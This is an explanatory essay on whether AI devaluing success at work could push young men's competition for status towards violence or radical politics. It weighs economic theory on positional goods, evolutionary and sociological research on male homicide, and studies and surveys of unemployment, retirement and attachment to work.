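# Status competition among young men when AI devalues success at work

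## What is the worry, and what would have to be true for it to come about?

Status competition is competition for rank in one another's eyes. In modern economies, much of this competition takes place through exams, jobs and pay. Artificial intelligence now does a growing share of the work that those exams and jobs reward, such as writing software or analysing accounts. Several economists and commentators have therefore asked what happens, to young men in particular, if doing well at work becomes rarer or stops earning much admiration. Some expect extremism and political upheaval, while others think men will find new things to be good at. No society has yet gone through such a change, so both groups argue from theory and loose historical parallels.

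### Status and the ways people gain it

Psychologists tend to define status narrowly. *Is the desire for status a fundamental human motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) defines it as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that other people give someone, and distinguishes it from power, financial success and the sense of belonging. By this definition, a retired surgeon whom the whole village consults has high status, while a lottery winner may have none. The paper reviews the research and concludes that the desire for status is a fundamental motive, since people's well-being, self-esteem and health all appear to depend on how much status others grant them. Because status is separate from money, a government can replace a man's wages with bank transfers without changing his status.

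People also gain rank by being feared, which the word "voluntary" leaves out. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* follows the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White in distinguishing dominance from prestige. Dominance is influence through threat, like that of a playground bully or a manager who can hold back a bonus. Prestige is influence that others give freely because they want to learn from someone's skill or knowledge, as pupils do with the best guitarist in the school. According to *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*, the two strategies are largely independent, and both work in North America and in small traditional communities.

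Much prestige comes from status ladders, which are recognised series of ranks that turn effort into standing. Examples include school grades and degrees, the steps from trainee to partner in a law firm, judo belts and the tiers of an online game. A ladder needs an audience that agrees on what its ranks mean. Most adults know roughly what a law partner is, but few could say whether the third tier of a particular game is impressive.

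### Why abundance cannot give everyone high rank

The usual argument that people would still have things to fight over if AI made everybody richer comes from the economist Fred Hirsch's *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Hirsch divided the economy in two. The material economy covers whatever rising productivity can keep supplying in greater amounts, including any service that machines can take over without the customer noticing a drop in quality. The positional economy covers things that are scarce by nature or by social convention, or that get worse when too many people use them.

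Hirsch never clearly defined "positional goods". In *What is a positional good?*, the philosopher Tyssedal (2025) reconstructs a definition: scarce goods whose supply can be increased little or not at all without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. The limit can be physical, as with Old Master paintings, or social. A status symbol loses its point once everybody owns one, and a beach is no longer undiscovered once enough tourists have found it.

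High rank is about as pure a case of social scarcity as there is. Only one of ten people in a contest can come first, however well fed they all are. In his chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, Hirsch argued that no amount of growth can satisfy the desire for social distinction or positions of leadership. Giving everyone more money does not help, because scarce goods of this kind go to the highest bidder. If every family received an extra £10,000, the same buyer would get the house on the hill at a higher price. People compete for sought-after jobs with qualifications. If three attractive posts go to the three best-qualified applicants, then as more people study, each has to study longer for a post that once required less. Hirsch thought this was plainly wasteful, since candidates spend more effort competing for the same number of jobs.

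The book has had critics from the start. Gershuny (1978), in *Standing on each other's shoulders?*, took its central claim to be that growth is nothing more than a rise in the price of scarce positional goods, and called that claim fallacious. The journalist Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, accepted the basic idea but thought Hirsch took it in a needlessly gloomy direction. Hirsch's son Donald, looking back after twenty-five years in *Note Biografiche*, pointed out that wide access to education may raise everyone's productivity, so schooling is only partly a competition. Tyssedal adds that "zero-sum", Hirsch's term for the contest, is only roughly right, because a nearly fixed supply can still grow a little.

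None of this does much damage to the narrow point that the number of first places does not grow with output, which is all the worry about young men needs from Hirsch. A condition in Tyssedal's reconstruction is a bigger problem for the worry, because it implies that fixed supply matters little in practice when good substitutes are available. Law firms have few partnerships, but people can create new status hierarchies whenever they like, and one town can have a best drummer, a best goalkeeper and a best angler. Much of the worry therefore depends on whether the people whose respect a man wants see a place in a new hierarchy as a decent substitute for a place in the old one.

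### Three ways AI can devalue success at work

The most familiar way for this to happen is for a man to lose a job he already has. In *From UBI to UHI (in three steps)*, the entrepreneur Diamandis (2026) gives the example of a 45-year-old logistics manager whose job disappears when the warehouse automates. Cases like his show up in official statistics, first as redundancies and then, often, as unemployment.

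The second way is that nobody hires him to begin with. The broadcaster Ratigan (2026), in *The Young Jobs Abyss Is the Biggest Risk We Face*, describes a firm that keeps its experienced staff, uses AI to make them faster and takes on fewer beginners. Its quarterly figures look fine, and the people it never hired don't appear on any list of layoffs. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call the consequence the "Missing Junior Loop". People acquire expert judgement by doing routine work, so a firm that automates that work also stops producing experts. A young man excluded this way can send off two hundred applications and still not know when he lost his chance or who is to blame.

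A young man might also get the job and keep it, but find that it no longer impresses anyone. Alice Evans, a social scientist at King's College London and Stanford, illustrates this in *How Might AI Affect Your Status?* (2025) with *Suits*, a television drama in which a young man without the proper credentials wins over a senior lawyer with his astonishing memory. Evans doubts that anyone could launch the series today, because a partner with a chatbot on his phone has no reason to be impressed by a colleague who memorises things. In Hirsch's terms, AI has moved feats of memory from the positional economy to the material one. Catalini and colleagues expect the same of any work that can be measured. They predict that pay for it will fall towards the cost of computing, however prestigious it used to be, while value moves to checking and vouching for what machines produce and to work that rests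 on status and human connection.

If AI lowers the prestige of every lawyer's work at once, lawyers keep their rank among themselves but lose status relative to other groups, such as surgeons or footballers. Something similar has happened before. In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, the economist Betsey Stevenson notes that machines eroded physical strength as a source of status, and that men went through an identity crisis in the twentieth century as physical labour lost its economic premium. Much of the lost prestige went to educated people. Stevenson worries that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at all kinds of intellectual work, might replace human skills altogether instead of changing which ones are valued.

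There is also some evidence that men leave work whose relative standing has dropped. A study by the economist Wu, reported in Fortune (2022), attributed 44 per cent of the rise in the rate at which American men without degrees left the labour force to four decades of falling earnings. Wu suggests that a job affirms a worker's position relative to people of the same age. But pay and standing fell together in that case, so the study cannot show what happens when pay holds steady and only admiration falls.

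### The worry as a chain of claims

Stated in full, the worry depends on six claims:

1. Young men compete for status harder than other people do.
2. Work, together with the schooling that leads to it, is their main status ladder.
3. AI weakens that ladder, in one or more of the three ways above.
4. The drive to compete survives and moves elsewhere.
5. Some of it moves into violence or radical politics.
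6. The amount that moves there is enough to threaten governments.

Each claim depends on the ones before it, so the worry as a whole can be doubtful even when every claim looks likely. Someone who gave each claim an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would put the chance of all six at about 26 per cent. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the claims are matters of degree. For example, AI may weaken the career ladder a little in accounting and a great deal in software.

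Whether AI is weakening the career ladder is disputed. *Young people should be optimistic about AI* (Burgess, 2026) cites an estimate by *The Economist* that AI has created about a million American jobs and destroyed about 200,000. That estimate is a real difficulty for predictions of mass unemployment, but less of one for Ratigan, because total employment can grow while beginners lose the jobs they trained for. The Stanford research Ratigan cites also found no widespread displacement, but it put employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations about 19 per cent below the level it would have reached had it kept pace with that of less exposed peers.

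It is also not obvious that young men are the main losers. Fortune (2026) reported that in the Stanford researchers' data, young women had weaker employment growth than young men of the same age, partly because women more often work in occupations exposed to AI. If that pattern holds, a worry specifically about men has to rest on how they react to a blocked career, because they are no more likely than women to face one.

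The step from blocked ambition to violence seems the least certain. If prestige and dominance really are largely independent strategies, a man who cannot win prestige will not automatically turn to dominance, even though dominance requires no employer or diploma. He might look for prestige in a gym or a band instead. The Getting Better Foundation's *Disconnected Young Men, Job Disruption, and the New Economy* makes the related objection that even in crises, most young men do not join violent movements. That is true, but it does not settle the matter, because the final two claims concern small minorities. In a country with five million young men, one in a thousand is five thousand people. Whether five thousand angry men amount to a crime problem or a threat to the state depends on who organises them and how strong the state is.

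### Who holds the worry, and who expects something milder

Evans makes the clearest case for the first half of the chain. She argues that automation and globalisation have already cut working-class men's earnings and their appeal as husbands, which fed a conservative backlash, and that generative AI could now do something similar to graduates by disrupting their "pathways to respect and romance". A companion essay, *Automation, Ageing & Men's Loss of Status*, describes a longer decline. The least educated men struggled to leave jobs that machines could do. In the United States between 1980 and 2017, women moved out of routine work and into professional jobs faster than men did. Older employees now stay on in senior posts and may block younger men's promotion. As a result, both the most and the least educated young men are less likely than earlier generations to outrank the women around them.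 The essay describes this as convergence between the sexes. Many people would call that progress, but a man who compares himself with his father may still feel it as a loss. Evans's argument covers respect, marriage and backlash, but does not extend to governments falling.

Diamandis writes that prolonged unemployment destroys identity and breeds radicalisation, and that a generation without economic footing has no stake in the stability of the system. Ratigan expects "armies, extremists and anyone offering belonging" to be ready to take in young adults who are angry at being shut out of work. The historian Peter Turchin argues that societies become unstable when they train more would-be elites than they have places for, and the essayist Rudolf Laine fears that AI will let capital do what ambitious people without capital used to do. Both ideas suggest a similar danger. Diamandis is not consistently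 alarmed, though. His *We've Seen This Before… Many Times* (2026) ranks 250 years of American upheaval on a scale he devised, with the unrest of 2025–26 ninth, and AI and robotics seventh among technological disruptions.

The economist Tyler Cowen expects status to change hands without much violence. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (2026), a talk at Google DeepMind, he predicted that people who now do well by following the rules, going from good schools into law, finance or consulting, will lose a lot of status, with perhaps two-thirds of them "toast" within 20 to 25 years. He expects the winners to be people absorbed in using AI, such as a 15-year-old with terrible grades who told Cowen about his own company, which builds AI agents. As knowing things earns less respect, Cowen expects competition to shift towards looks, charisma and appearing in person. He thinks most people outside universities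 will find that shift rather attractive, and he does not expect mass unemployment.

Cowen's forecast is about people in general and doesn't discuss young men specifically, but he accepts more of the worry than its cheerful tone suggests. He agrees that AI upsets the old status ladder and that competition moves elsewhere. He also says that rule-followers more or less run many countries, and he can imagine political movements that try to slow or stop the change. He advises being agnostic about an upheaval this large, and says an agnostic ought to be worried when things are currently going well.

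Stevenson offers a different reason for calm, arguing that paid work need not carry so much of a person's worth. Roles such as parent or trusted adviser in the community give people meaning without a wage, and some research finds that lower-paid workers gain a sense of purpose when they retire. However, a man of 23 cannot give retirement as a respectable reason for not working. Stevenson also worries that adjustment could be slow. Real wages in Britain stagnated or barely rose from 1760 to 1840 while output per head grew, and the typical person born as the new machines were spreading reached the end of their working life before seeing the benefit.

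## Do young men compete for status more fiercely than other people?

Concern about young men in particular starts from the idea that they compete harder for status than anyone else and accept more danger to get it. Most of the evidence comes from homicides, which police record more reliably than other crimes. It is clear evidence that young men take more physical risks than women or older men, but much weaker evidence that they want status more. In their review, Anderson and colleagues treated the desire for status as common to people in general, and a woman competing for a professorship may want it as badly as a 20-year-old man in a bar fight.

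### Homicide in Detroit

The Canadian psychologists Margo Wilson and Martin Daly coined the term "young male syndrome". Wilson and Daly (1985), in *Competitiveness, risk taking, and violence*, examined homicides in Detroit in 1972. Both killers and victims were typically young men, and unemployed and unmarried men were far more common among them than in the general population.

Wilson and Daly inferred that many of these killings, perhaps most, were contests over status. They drew on an older study of Philadelphia, which attributed 37 per cent of homicides to quarrels of "relatively trivial origin", such as an insult, a curse or a shove (Farsang and Kocsor, 2016, *The Young Male Syndrome Revisited*). These quarrels are less trivial to the men involved, because a man who lets an insult pass in front of his friends loses standing and may expect others to push him around afterwards. If he answers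 it, his opponent faces the same problem, and neither can back down without losing standing. Wilson and Daly call such quarrels disputes over "face".

The later paper *A Lifespan Perspective on Homicidal Violence* breaks the Detroit figures down by age. Employed and unemployed male teenagers killed unrelated men at the same rate, but at every later age unemployed men killed much more often than employed men. Marriage showed a similar pattern, with little difference between single and married men when they were very young and a large one after 25. This fits the idea that status is relative. Hardly anyone looks down on a 17-year-old for having no job, but by 30 most of his old classmates have one. The pattern also fits another explanation, that violent men have trouble keeping jobs and staying married.

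Wilson and Daly also wanted to know whether young men were especially murderous or just especially willing to take risks. They divided American driver deaths in 1970 by the miles that each age group and sex had driven. Men died more often per mile than women, and the gap was widest in the late teens and early twenties. Other research suggested that young men were not worse at handling a car, but that they sped, tailgated and ran amber lights more, underestimated the danger and overrated their own skill.

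### Why evolution might favour the gamble

Wilson and Daly's explanation relies on sexual selection, the part of natural selection that comes from competition for mates. It has four steps.

1. A woman has to carry and nurse each child, which limits how many she can have. A man faces no such limit if he has several partners.
2. Men's numbers of children can therefore vary more than women's. Among the Kipsigis of Kenya, some men have had as many as 12 wives, and every extra wife for one man makes it harder for another to find one.
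3. If rank and resources help to decide which men marry, winning a contest for rank is worth more to a man than to a woman. A man who is heading for no children at all also has less to lose.
4. Over many generations, men who gambled in such circumstances left more descendants than men who didn't, so today's men inherited the tendency.

An invented example shows why the third step matters. Suppose a fight gives a man a 20 per cent chance of winning enough respect to marry and have three children, and a 10 per cent chance of dying. If he otherwise expects no children, fighting raises his expected number from zero to 0.6. At the same odds, a man who already expects three children and would have only one more if he won gains 0.2 on average and loses 0.3, so fighting lowers his expected number by 0.1.

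The theory claims only that evolution made risks feel most tempting to men who are young, poor and single. The men don't have to be thinking about children when they take those risks. Blake and Brooks, in *Societies Should Not Ignore Their Incel Problem*, add that economic inequality should strengthen the effect, because it concentrates women's attention on fewer, richer men. Kanazawa and Still, in *Why Men Commit Crimes (and Why They Desist)*, extend the theory to theft.

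### The same curve at very different heights

If the tendency is inherited, it should appear everywhere, and the age pattern more or less does. In *Killing the competition*, Daly and Wilson (1990) calculated how often people killed unrelated members of their own sex in Canada, England and Wales, Chicago and Detroit. The patterns by age and sex were virtually identical. In their later figures, the killers' median age was 26 in Canada, 24 in Chicago and 25 in England and Wales.

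In the 1990 study, the rate of killings ranged from 3.7 per million people a year in England and Wales to 216.3 in the most violent of the four places, a 58-fold difference. Whatever young men inherit, the rate can still differ this much between societies.

In the United States, the risk of being killed follows the same pattern as the risk of killing. According to PsyPost's *The evolutionary psychology of mass shootings* (2015), Wilson and Daly found that in 1975 ten-year-old boys and girls were equally likely to die by homicide, but men in their twenties were six times as likely as women to die that way.

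Farsang and Kocsor checked the pattern against 389 homicide cases in Hungary (2011–13) and 510 in Australia (2008–10). Men made up 83 per cent of the Hungarian offenders and 88 per cent of the Australian ones. Offending rates peaked at ages 18 to 24 in both countries. At those ages, Hungary had 6.4 male offenders per 100,000 men a year, or only about one in 16,000, compared with 2.8 per 100,000 at ages 35 to 59.

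In Detroit, victims had resembled their killers, but in Hungary 76 per cent of male victims were 35 or older, compared with 45 per cent of male offenders. Australian victims were also older than offenders, though by less. Farsang and Kocsor point out that most evidence for young men killing each other over trifles comes from the United States, where guns are easy to get. A shove outside a bar is more likely to end in a death there than in Budapest. Their figures include killings within families, whereas Wilson and Daly's comparisons across places covered only unrelated people, so the test is imperfect. Still, the figures weaken the claim that most homicides everywhere are status contests between young men.

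### Does a surplus of men mean more violence?

China allowed a more direct test of the evolutionary argument. If competition for wives makes men reckless, men should become more reckless when there are fewer women to marry. The one-child policy of 1979, a preference for sons and the spread of prenatal scans together produced such a shortage. In *Sex Ratios and Crime*, Edlund, Li and colleagues (2013) compared 30 provinces between 1988 and 2004, when the number of men per 100 women aged 16 to 25 rose from 102 to 106 and arrests for violent and property crime rose by 82 per cent. They estimated that a 1 per cent rise in the sex ratio raised crime by about 3.4 per cent, which would explain roughly a seventh of the increase.

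Edlund and colleagues considered three ways in which extra men might raise crime. The first is that men commit most crime, but this could explain at most a 0.5 per cent rise in crime for each 1 per cent rise in the ratio of men to women. The second is that marriage may calm men down, so a shortage of wives would leave more men prone to crime. But Chinese men married at about 25 on average, so most of the age group studied would have been single anyway. The researchers therefore leaned towards the third, an incentive effect in which single men take more risks to improve their chances of marrying.

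Their model of this effect treats marriage as a lottery with a fixed number of equal prizes. Men buy tickets by working, studying or stealing. When there are as many women as men, nobody needs a ticket. As women become scarcer, each man buys more. If a share *u* of men will end up without a wife, and marriage is worth *z* to each man, the model's equation simplifies for a large population to:

spending per man = *z* × *u* × ln(1/*u*)

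In a model of men competing for wives, when there are 102 men per 100 women, each man spends about 8 per cent of what marriage is worth to him on the competition. At 106 men per 100 women, he spends about 16 per cent. Spending peaks at about 158 men per 100 women, when 37 per cent of men will not find a wife. Past that point the odds are so poor that men start to give up and do something else. The model would apply equally well to graduate jobs. If AI removes some of those jobs, the model implies that competition will be fiercer at first, and that applicants will give up once most of them expect to fail.

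The Chinese evidence linking the sex ratio to crime is less certain than it first appears. Both rose nationwide, so they would move together even if neither affected the other. When Edlund and colleagues allowed for nationwide changes from year to year, the estimated effect turned negative. It became positive again only after they also gave each province its own time trend. They argue, reasonably, that these trends capture local conditions they could not measure, but a result that changes sign with the method deserves caution. Most of the crime was also theft, and property offences made up at least 77 per cent of criminal cases in every year from 1981 to 2004. Even a solid link would therefore be better evidence of poor men wanting money than of disputes over face.

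Schacht, Rauch and Mulder (2014), in *Too many men*, collected 20 studies of sex ratios and violence from around the world. Nine found more violence where there were more men, nine found less, and two found neither. All six comparisons of homicide or violent crime across countries found less violence where there were more men. The studies that found more violence included two of homicide in India, one of crime in China, and several of violence against women.

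Schacht and colleagues also challenge the theory. Every child has one mother and one father, so a successful man's chances of finding extra partners depend on how many women are available. When women are scarce, a man who leaves his partner may wait a long time for another, and he may do better to stay and help raise his children. A shortage of women should therefore make men more faithful and less combative. Schacht and colleagues tested this in 15 small-scale societies, using a standard measure of inequality in reproduction (the variance in men's number of children, divided by the square of the average). Inequality between men tended to be lower in societies with more men relative to women, but with only 15 data points, the results were also consistent with no trend or a rising one.

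Schacht and colleagues (2016) found that crimes connected with men's pursuit of partners were least common in American counties where men outnumbered women. The study covered all 3,082 counties, according to the website Broadly. Violence and imprisonment remove men from a place, which may explain some of the correlation. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with a theory that predicts more violence wherever men outnumber women.

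AI will not change the ratio of men to women, so the evidence on sex ratios is relevant mainly as a test of whether men reliably turn violent when their prospects are blocked, and they don't. Where men outnumber women, they seem to steal or fight more in some places, but in others they marry earlier and make more effort to keep their wives.

### Does marriage make men less violent?

Wilson and Daly compared homicide rates by marital status in Detroit and in Canada between 1974 and 1983. In both places, married men killed unrelated men less often than unmarried men of the same age did. Marriage could be the cause, or women could be avoiding violent men. To separate these explanations, Wilson and Daly looked at Canadian men whose marriages had ended. At every age, divorced and widowed men killed about as often as single men and far more often than married men. Violent men might be more likely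 to divorce, but widowhood is less likely to single them out, so the result suggests that marriage itself has some effect. However, the numbers were small, and widowers have lost much more than their standing as husbands.

Marriage also cannot explain the whole age pattern, because married men became less violent with age too. Nobody had yet analysed marriage, jobs, fatherhood and age together. The University of Utah's *More than a few good men* reports a separate study by the anthropologists Schacht and Kramer, who found that places with more men than women tended to have more marriage, stronger commitment and more involved fathers. The results look worse where a few men take several wives each. *Polygynous neighbors, excess men* combined maps of conflict in rural Africa with survey answers and found that young men from polygynous groups felt more unequally treated than those from monogamous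 groups and were more willing to use violence.

These findings give some reason to care whether AI damages young men's marriage prospects, but they do not suggest that most single men are dangerous. Even most self-described "incels", men angry about being involuntarily celibate, commit no violence.

### Why the same drive can produce a cabinetmaker

Violence is only one way to win a contest for rank. Schacht and colleagues describe three men competing for a wife: one steals, one fights and one works late at the office. Among the Yanomamö of Venezuela, successful warriors have had several wives. Kipsigis men gained several wives by building up wealth through trade, theft and inheritance. A Makushi man in Guyana worked for his bride's family. Edlund and colleagues note that other economists have linked China's high savings rate to its surplus of sons, which suggests that some men responded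 to the shortage of wives by saving more.

Henrich and Gil-White's theory of prestige explains why there are so many peaceful routes to status. It starts from the premise that humans learn most of what they know from other people. A beginner gains by copying the best hunter or potter, but has to get close enough to watch and ask questions. In exchange for access, he defers to the expert by listening, running errands, offering praise and taking the expert's side. Experts therefore benefit from being worth copying, and newcomers who cannot judge skill directly can look to the people others already admire. Chimpanzees have dominance, but they have little use for prestige because they do little cultural learning.

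Any skill that other people want to learn can earn prestige, so the same young man might become a cabinetmaker, a striker or a chemist, depending on what the people around him admire. Competing hard can also earn it. A promising chemist may work 80 hours a week to publish before a rival, and the loser may complain in a letter to the journal. On this account, a society that admires many skills can give many competitive young men a way to gain status.

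If learners defer to skilled people in exchange for access to their skill, they may defer less when a chatbot can teach them instead. Prestige should then hold up best where people still need a human to learn from, or where they care about the performance itself, as they do in football. Henrich and Gil-White were not writing about AI, and people may still admire experts they no longer need to learn from.

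### Social explanations and what each would predict

Many sociologists attribute young men's violence to upbringing and the presence of onlookers. Boys learn that a man should not back down, and friends enforce the rule. *Inside the Mind of an Angry Young Man*, a student paper by Khan, notes that male witnesses make status disputes escalate. In the Harvard Gazette's *The rise of 'incels'*, the psychologist Miriam Lindner describes another account, in which a man who has failed to live up to his masculinity uses aggression to try to "repair" it in the eyes of others. Social control theory holds that family, school and work keep most people out of trouble, and that young men offend when those ties are loose. Policing and gun laws also affect how many quarrels end in a death.

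Wilson and Daly thought such theories explained the age curve only after the fact. Their example was labelling theory, which says that people treated as criminals come to act like criminals. One sociologist had used it to explain why offending falls with age, while another had used it to predict that offending should keep rising. Wilson and Daly's criticism is fair for the shape of the curve, but it doesn't help evolutionary theory explain the 58-fold difference in level, which norms, guns and police are far more likely to explain. They accept that jobs and marriage may explain a substantial part of the fall in violence with age, so the two kinds of explanation are compatible, but they lead to different expectations if AI devalues success at work.

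According to the evolutionary account, young, single men of low status compete most fiercely, and they respond to their standing relative to other men. If AI lowered every man's career prospects equally, their ranks would barely change, and perhaps their behaviour wouldn't either. Fiercer competition would be more likely if AI made a few young men very successful and left the rest behind.

The masculinity account attributes the danger to the gap between what a man expected to be and what he became. It predicts the strongest reaction among men brought up to be breadwinners, including men of 45, and a weaker one where caring for children or coaching a team already counts as a man's achievement. Social control theory puts more weight on the working day, which fills a young man's time and surrounds him with older colleagues, so losing his job would matter even if nobody thought less of him. A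 demanding apprenticeship or sports club might replace much of what he had lost, even if it had no prestige.

The accounts differ most in what they predict for boys who grow up never expecting a career. If violence comes from failing to meet an expectation, those boys should be less violent than their older brothers, who trained for jobs that disappeared. If it comes from an inherited willingness to take risks for status, they will be just as competitive, and much will depend on what the other boys at school admire.

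## How much of a man's standing comes from his work?

AI can take away only the standing that men get from work, and nobody has quantified how much that is. The closest evidence comes from men who lost their jobs, workers who told a pollster what it would take to make them quit, and men whose pay fell behind other people's. It suggests that a job gives most people a good deal besides money, and that respect is only one part of that. It also suggests that being out of work hurts more when most other men have jobs.

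### The village that lost its factory

The textile factory in Marienthal, a village about twenty miles from Vienna, shut down in 1929. A research team from Vienna arrived two years later. According to the website Migrant Knowledge (2020), they kept records on 478 families and collected life histories from 62 people and time sheets from 80. Their book, *Marienthal* by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel (1933), reports that one family in five had anyone in regular work and that incomes averaged a quarter of normal wages. Some families had gone without sugar for two years.

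Such misery mostly made people in Marienthal withdraw, though many activists and social scientists of the time had expected it to make them rebel. The village had been a Social Democratic stronghold with busy clubs and a workers' library. People now had all day to read, yet they borrowed fewer books and paid less attention to newspapers. Clubs declined unless membership brought money. The cycling club grew because it offered insurance. In a 1934 abstract of the study, Beaumont reported that 69 per cent of villagers were resigned, 23 per cent unbroken and 8 per cent desperate or apathetic. Poorer families tended to be in a worse state of mind.

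Near the end of the fieldwork, someone noticed that men crossed the main street more slowly than women and stopped more often. The researchers hid and timed people with a stopwatch, which confirmed it. They concluded that the women were only unpaid, not really unemployed, because running a household still filled their day. Of 100 men, 88 carried no watch, according to a 1939 summary by Oeser.

The Marienthal study cannot show what losing work does to people who still have enough to eat. The difference between men and women is more informative, since husbands and wives shared the same poverty. When Marie Jahoda went back in late 1933, she supported the Austrian government's labour scheme for the unemployed, even though she opposed that authoritarian government, because she had concluded that only work of some kind could counter the villagers' resignation.

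### What a job gives besides pay

Jahoda later turned her findings into a theory. A job's obvious purpose is to earn a living, but she argued that it also meets five psychological needs that nobody designed it to meet:

- **Time structure:** it divides up the day, the week and the year.
- **Social contact:** it brings regular dealings with people outside the family.
- **Collective purpose:** it lets a person feel useful to others.
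- **Status:** other people value someone with a job, and almost any job earns more respect than unemployment.
- **Activity:** it sets goals that get people moving when they might otherwise sit idle.

Jahoda thought that hobbies and voluntary work could partly meet these needs, but seldom well enough to replace a job. Paul, Scholl and colleagues (2023), in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health*, tested the theory by pooling earlier studies. Employed people scored higher than unemployed people on all five needs, and each need predicted mental health even after controlling for money and the other needs. Together, money and the five needs explained only 19 per cent of the variation in mental health. The link may run both ways, since depressed people find it harder to keep a job and may feel less respected than they are.

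The psychologist David Fryer objected that Jahoda had underrated money. He argued that unemployment harms people mostly by leaving them too poor to plan their lives. An Australian study of unemployed people partly supported both views. Financial strain was the best predictor of how they felt, but status, time structure and collective purpose also mattered.

Status is one of the five items on the list, and a young man who loses his job may miss the regular schedule more than the status.

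### What would make people leave their jobs?

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) asked about these motives directly. The polling organisation More in Common surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Workers rated the importance of eight features of working life, such as pay, a sense of purpose and "social status or recognition from others". Jacobs sorted 6,224 of the respondents into four profiles according to what they rated highest. The rest had no job or no clear priority.

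Jacobs also asked what guaranteed income would persuade people to quit. The offers ranged from 60 to 120 per cent of current salary, in steps of ten points, and let people keep benefits such as pensions and paid leave. Just over half of all workers would leave for 80 per cent of their salary and about three-quarters for 100 per cent, but 20 per cent refused even 120 per cent.

| What the worker values most | Share of workers | Typical (median) offer needed to quit, as % of salary | Refused even 120% | Would seek paid work or start a business |
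|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, learning, contribution | 33% | 90% | 23% | 46% |
| Pay and benefits | 26% | 80% | 14% | 39% |
| Community at work | 23% | 80% | 17% | 46% |
| Status | 17% | 70% | 17% | 55% |

Jacobs had expected everyone who valued work for more than its pay to demand extra money to give it up. The status-driven workers did the opposite, and a simple model shows how that can happen:

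*T* = *M* + (*W* − *O*) / *α*

*T* is the smallest payment that would persuade someone to leave their job, *M* is their present pay, *W* is the value to them of everything else the job provides, and *O* is the value of what they could get outside it. Dividing by *α*, the worth of an extra pound to that person, converts the difference between *W* and *O* into money. Suppose a man earns £30,000 a year and the respect he gets at work is worth £4,000 a year to him. If he expects £7,000 worth of respect a year from running his own business while the guaranteed income pays the rent, he will leave for £27,000 a year. A man who loves the work itself would lose it by leaving, so he asks for more than his salary.

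The survey results fit this account, but less neatly than the table suggests. After Jacobs adjusted for age, income, occupation and country, the status-driven workers who named a price asked for 74 per cent of salary, compared with 76 per cent for the pay-driven. When Jacobs also counted the people who refused every offer, that gap was too small to distinguish from chance. Similar adjustments reduced the share of status-driven workers who would seek other paid work or start a business from 55 to 49 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for both the purpose and community groups. The evidence is firmer that status-driven workers are less attached to their present job than people who love what they do, and at least as keen to go on working somewhere.

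That is only partly reassuring, because most of these workers would look for status in another job or a business, and these may offer less of it if AI devalues success at work in general. Jacobs grouped the possible answers into leisure, volunteering or family care, and paid work, so the results would not identify men who planned to seek status through politics or fighting.

Jacobs gives no separate figures for young men, but younger workers were more likely to be status-driven, by about three percentage points for every ten years of age. Men were only 1.6 points more likely than women to be status-driven, a difference that could easily be chance. The low price of status-driven workers also showed up mainly among people aged 41 or under. Like the homicide evidence, the survey gives little reason to think that young men want status more than young women do.

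The 17 per cent is also uncertain because it depends on a single question about status, which some people may not like to admit they care about. The share was about 10 per cent in Britain and the United States, 22 per cent in Denmark and 27 per cent in India, where the online sample consisted mostly of graduates. Jacobs counted workers who rated status and pay equally high as status-driven. The answers were hypothetical, since nobody had to resign. Jacobs also works at Google DeepMind, which supported the survey and has an interest in how the public sees AI. The results do not obviously favour the company, though, since Jacobs concludes that a basic income may fail to make up for lost work.

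### Did status-driven workers turn to populists?

Jacobs wanted to explain why workers exposed to automation in several rich countries have moved towards the populist right, even where welfare payments made up for some of their losses. One explanation is that money cannot restore lost status. If so, people who work for status should react most strongly to AI.

The four profiles were about equally likely to favour a right-wing or populist party, and expecting AI to take one's own job made no clear difference to this in any profile. The pay-driven were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on national politics. In Britain, where Jacobs asked extra questions, they were also the furthest left on economics.

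Workers who expected AI to replace them were less pessimistic about its political effects than other workers, especially if they were driven by status. More than half of the status-driven workers who expected to be replaced also thought AI would be good for the number of jobs in their industry, compared with 23 per cent of the pay-driven. Perhaps many of the status-driven workers pictured themselves moving up.

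Jacobs also found that workers who expected AI to damage jobs across their industry were much more pessimistic about its effect on politics. The link was somewhat stronger among workers driven by purpose, community or status than among those driven by pay. Some of the link must come from the questions, since a person who thinks AI is bad for jobs will probably say it is bad for politics too. In Britain, status-driven workers who expected such damage were also more likely to call the system rigged. They were no more eager to tear institutions down, and across the four countries they were slightly less likely to favour a populist party. The survey included only 168 status-driven workers in Britain, and Jacobs stresses that the results cannot show causation.

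The respondents had jobs and were imagining a loss. The survey therefore gives little support to the idea that threatened status-seekers are already moving towards populists, but it doesn't show what they would do after a few years without work.

### People who already live without work

*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) is the best guide for that. It reviews research on several groups who do not work or do not need to. Chan, Bales and colleagues, who wrote it, also work at Google DeepMind.

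Unemployed people become much less satisfied with their lives, although their daily mood may hardly change, since free time is often more pleasant than work. Their physical health can suffer too. After plant closures in Denmark, a country with generous welfare, workers who lost their jobs were 79 per cent more likely to die in that year, and still 11 per cent more likely twenty years later. Across many studies, unemployment did more psychological harm to men than to women. In Germany, living with a partner reduced the harm for women and increased it for men. Unemployment in youth may have especially lasting effects.

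Retired people don't work either, and most of them are fine. In one study that followed people through retirement, about 70 per cent felt much the same afterwards, 25 per cent dipped and recovered, and 5 per cent improved. The exceptions are the 20 to 30 per cent who feel they were forced to retire, whose well-being falls much as it does in unemployment.

In American and Swedish studies, 85 to 89 per cent of lottery winners kept working, though many of the Swedes took time off or cut their hours. Average prizes ranged from just under $400,000 to $7.2 million across the studies. But these winners had friends who also had jobs, so the studies don't show what a man would do if few of his friends worked.

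Chan and colleagues explain the differences between these groups by three factors. The first is whether people chose to stop working, which separates willing retirees from workers who were made redundant. The second is whether they find substitutes for what a job provides. Older volunteers benefit from as little as an hour or two a week, but most of them have had a career, and nobody knows whether two hours at a food bank would do as much for a 22-year-old man who has never had a job. The third is the social setting, meaning how strongly the people around them expect adults to work and how well the state protects those who don't.

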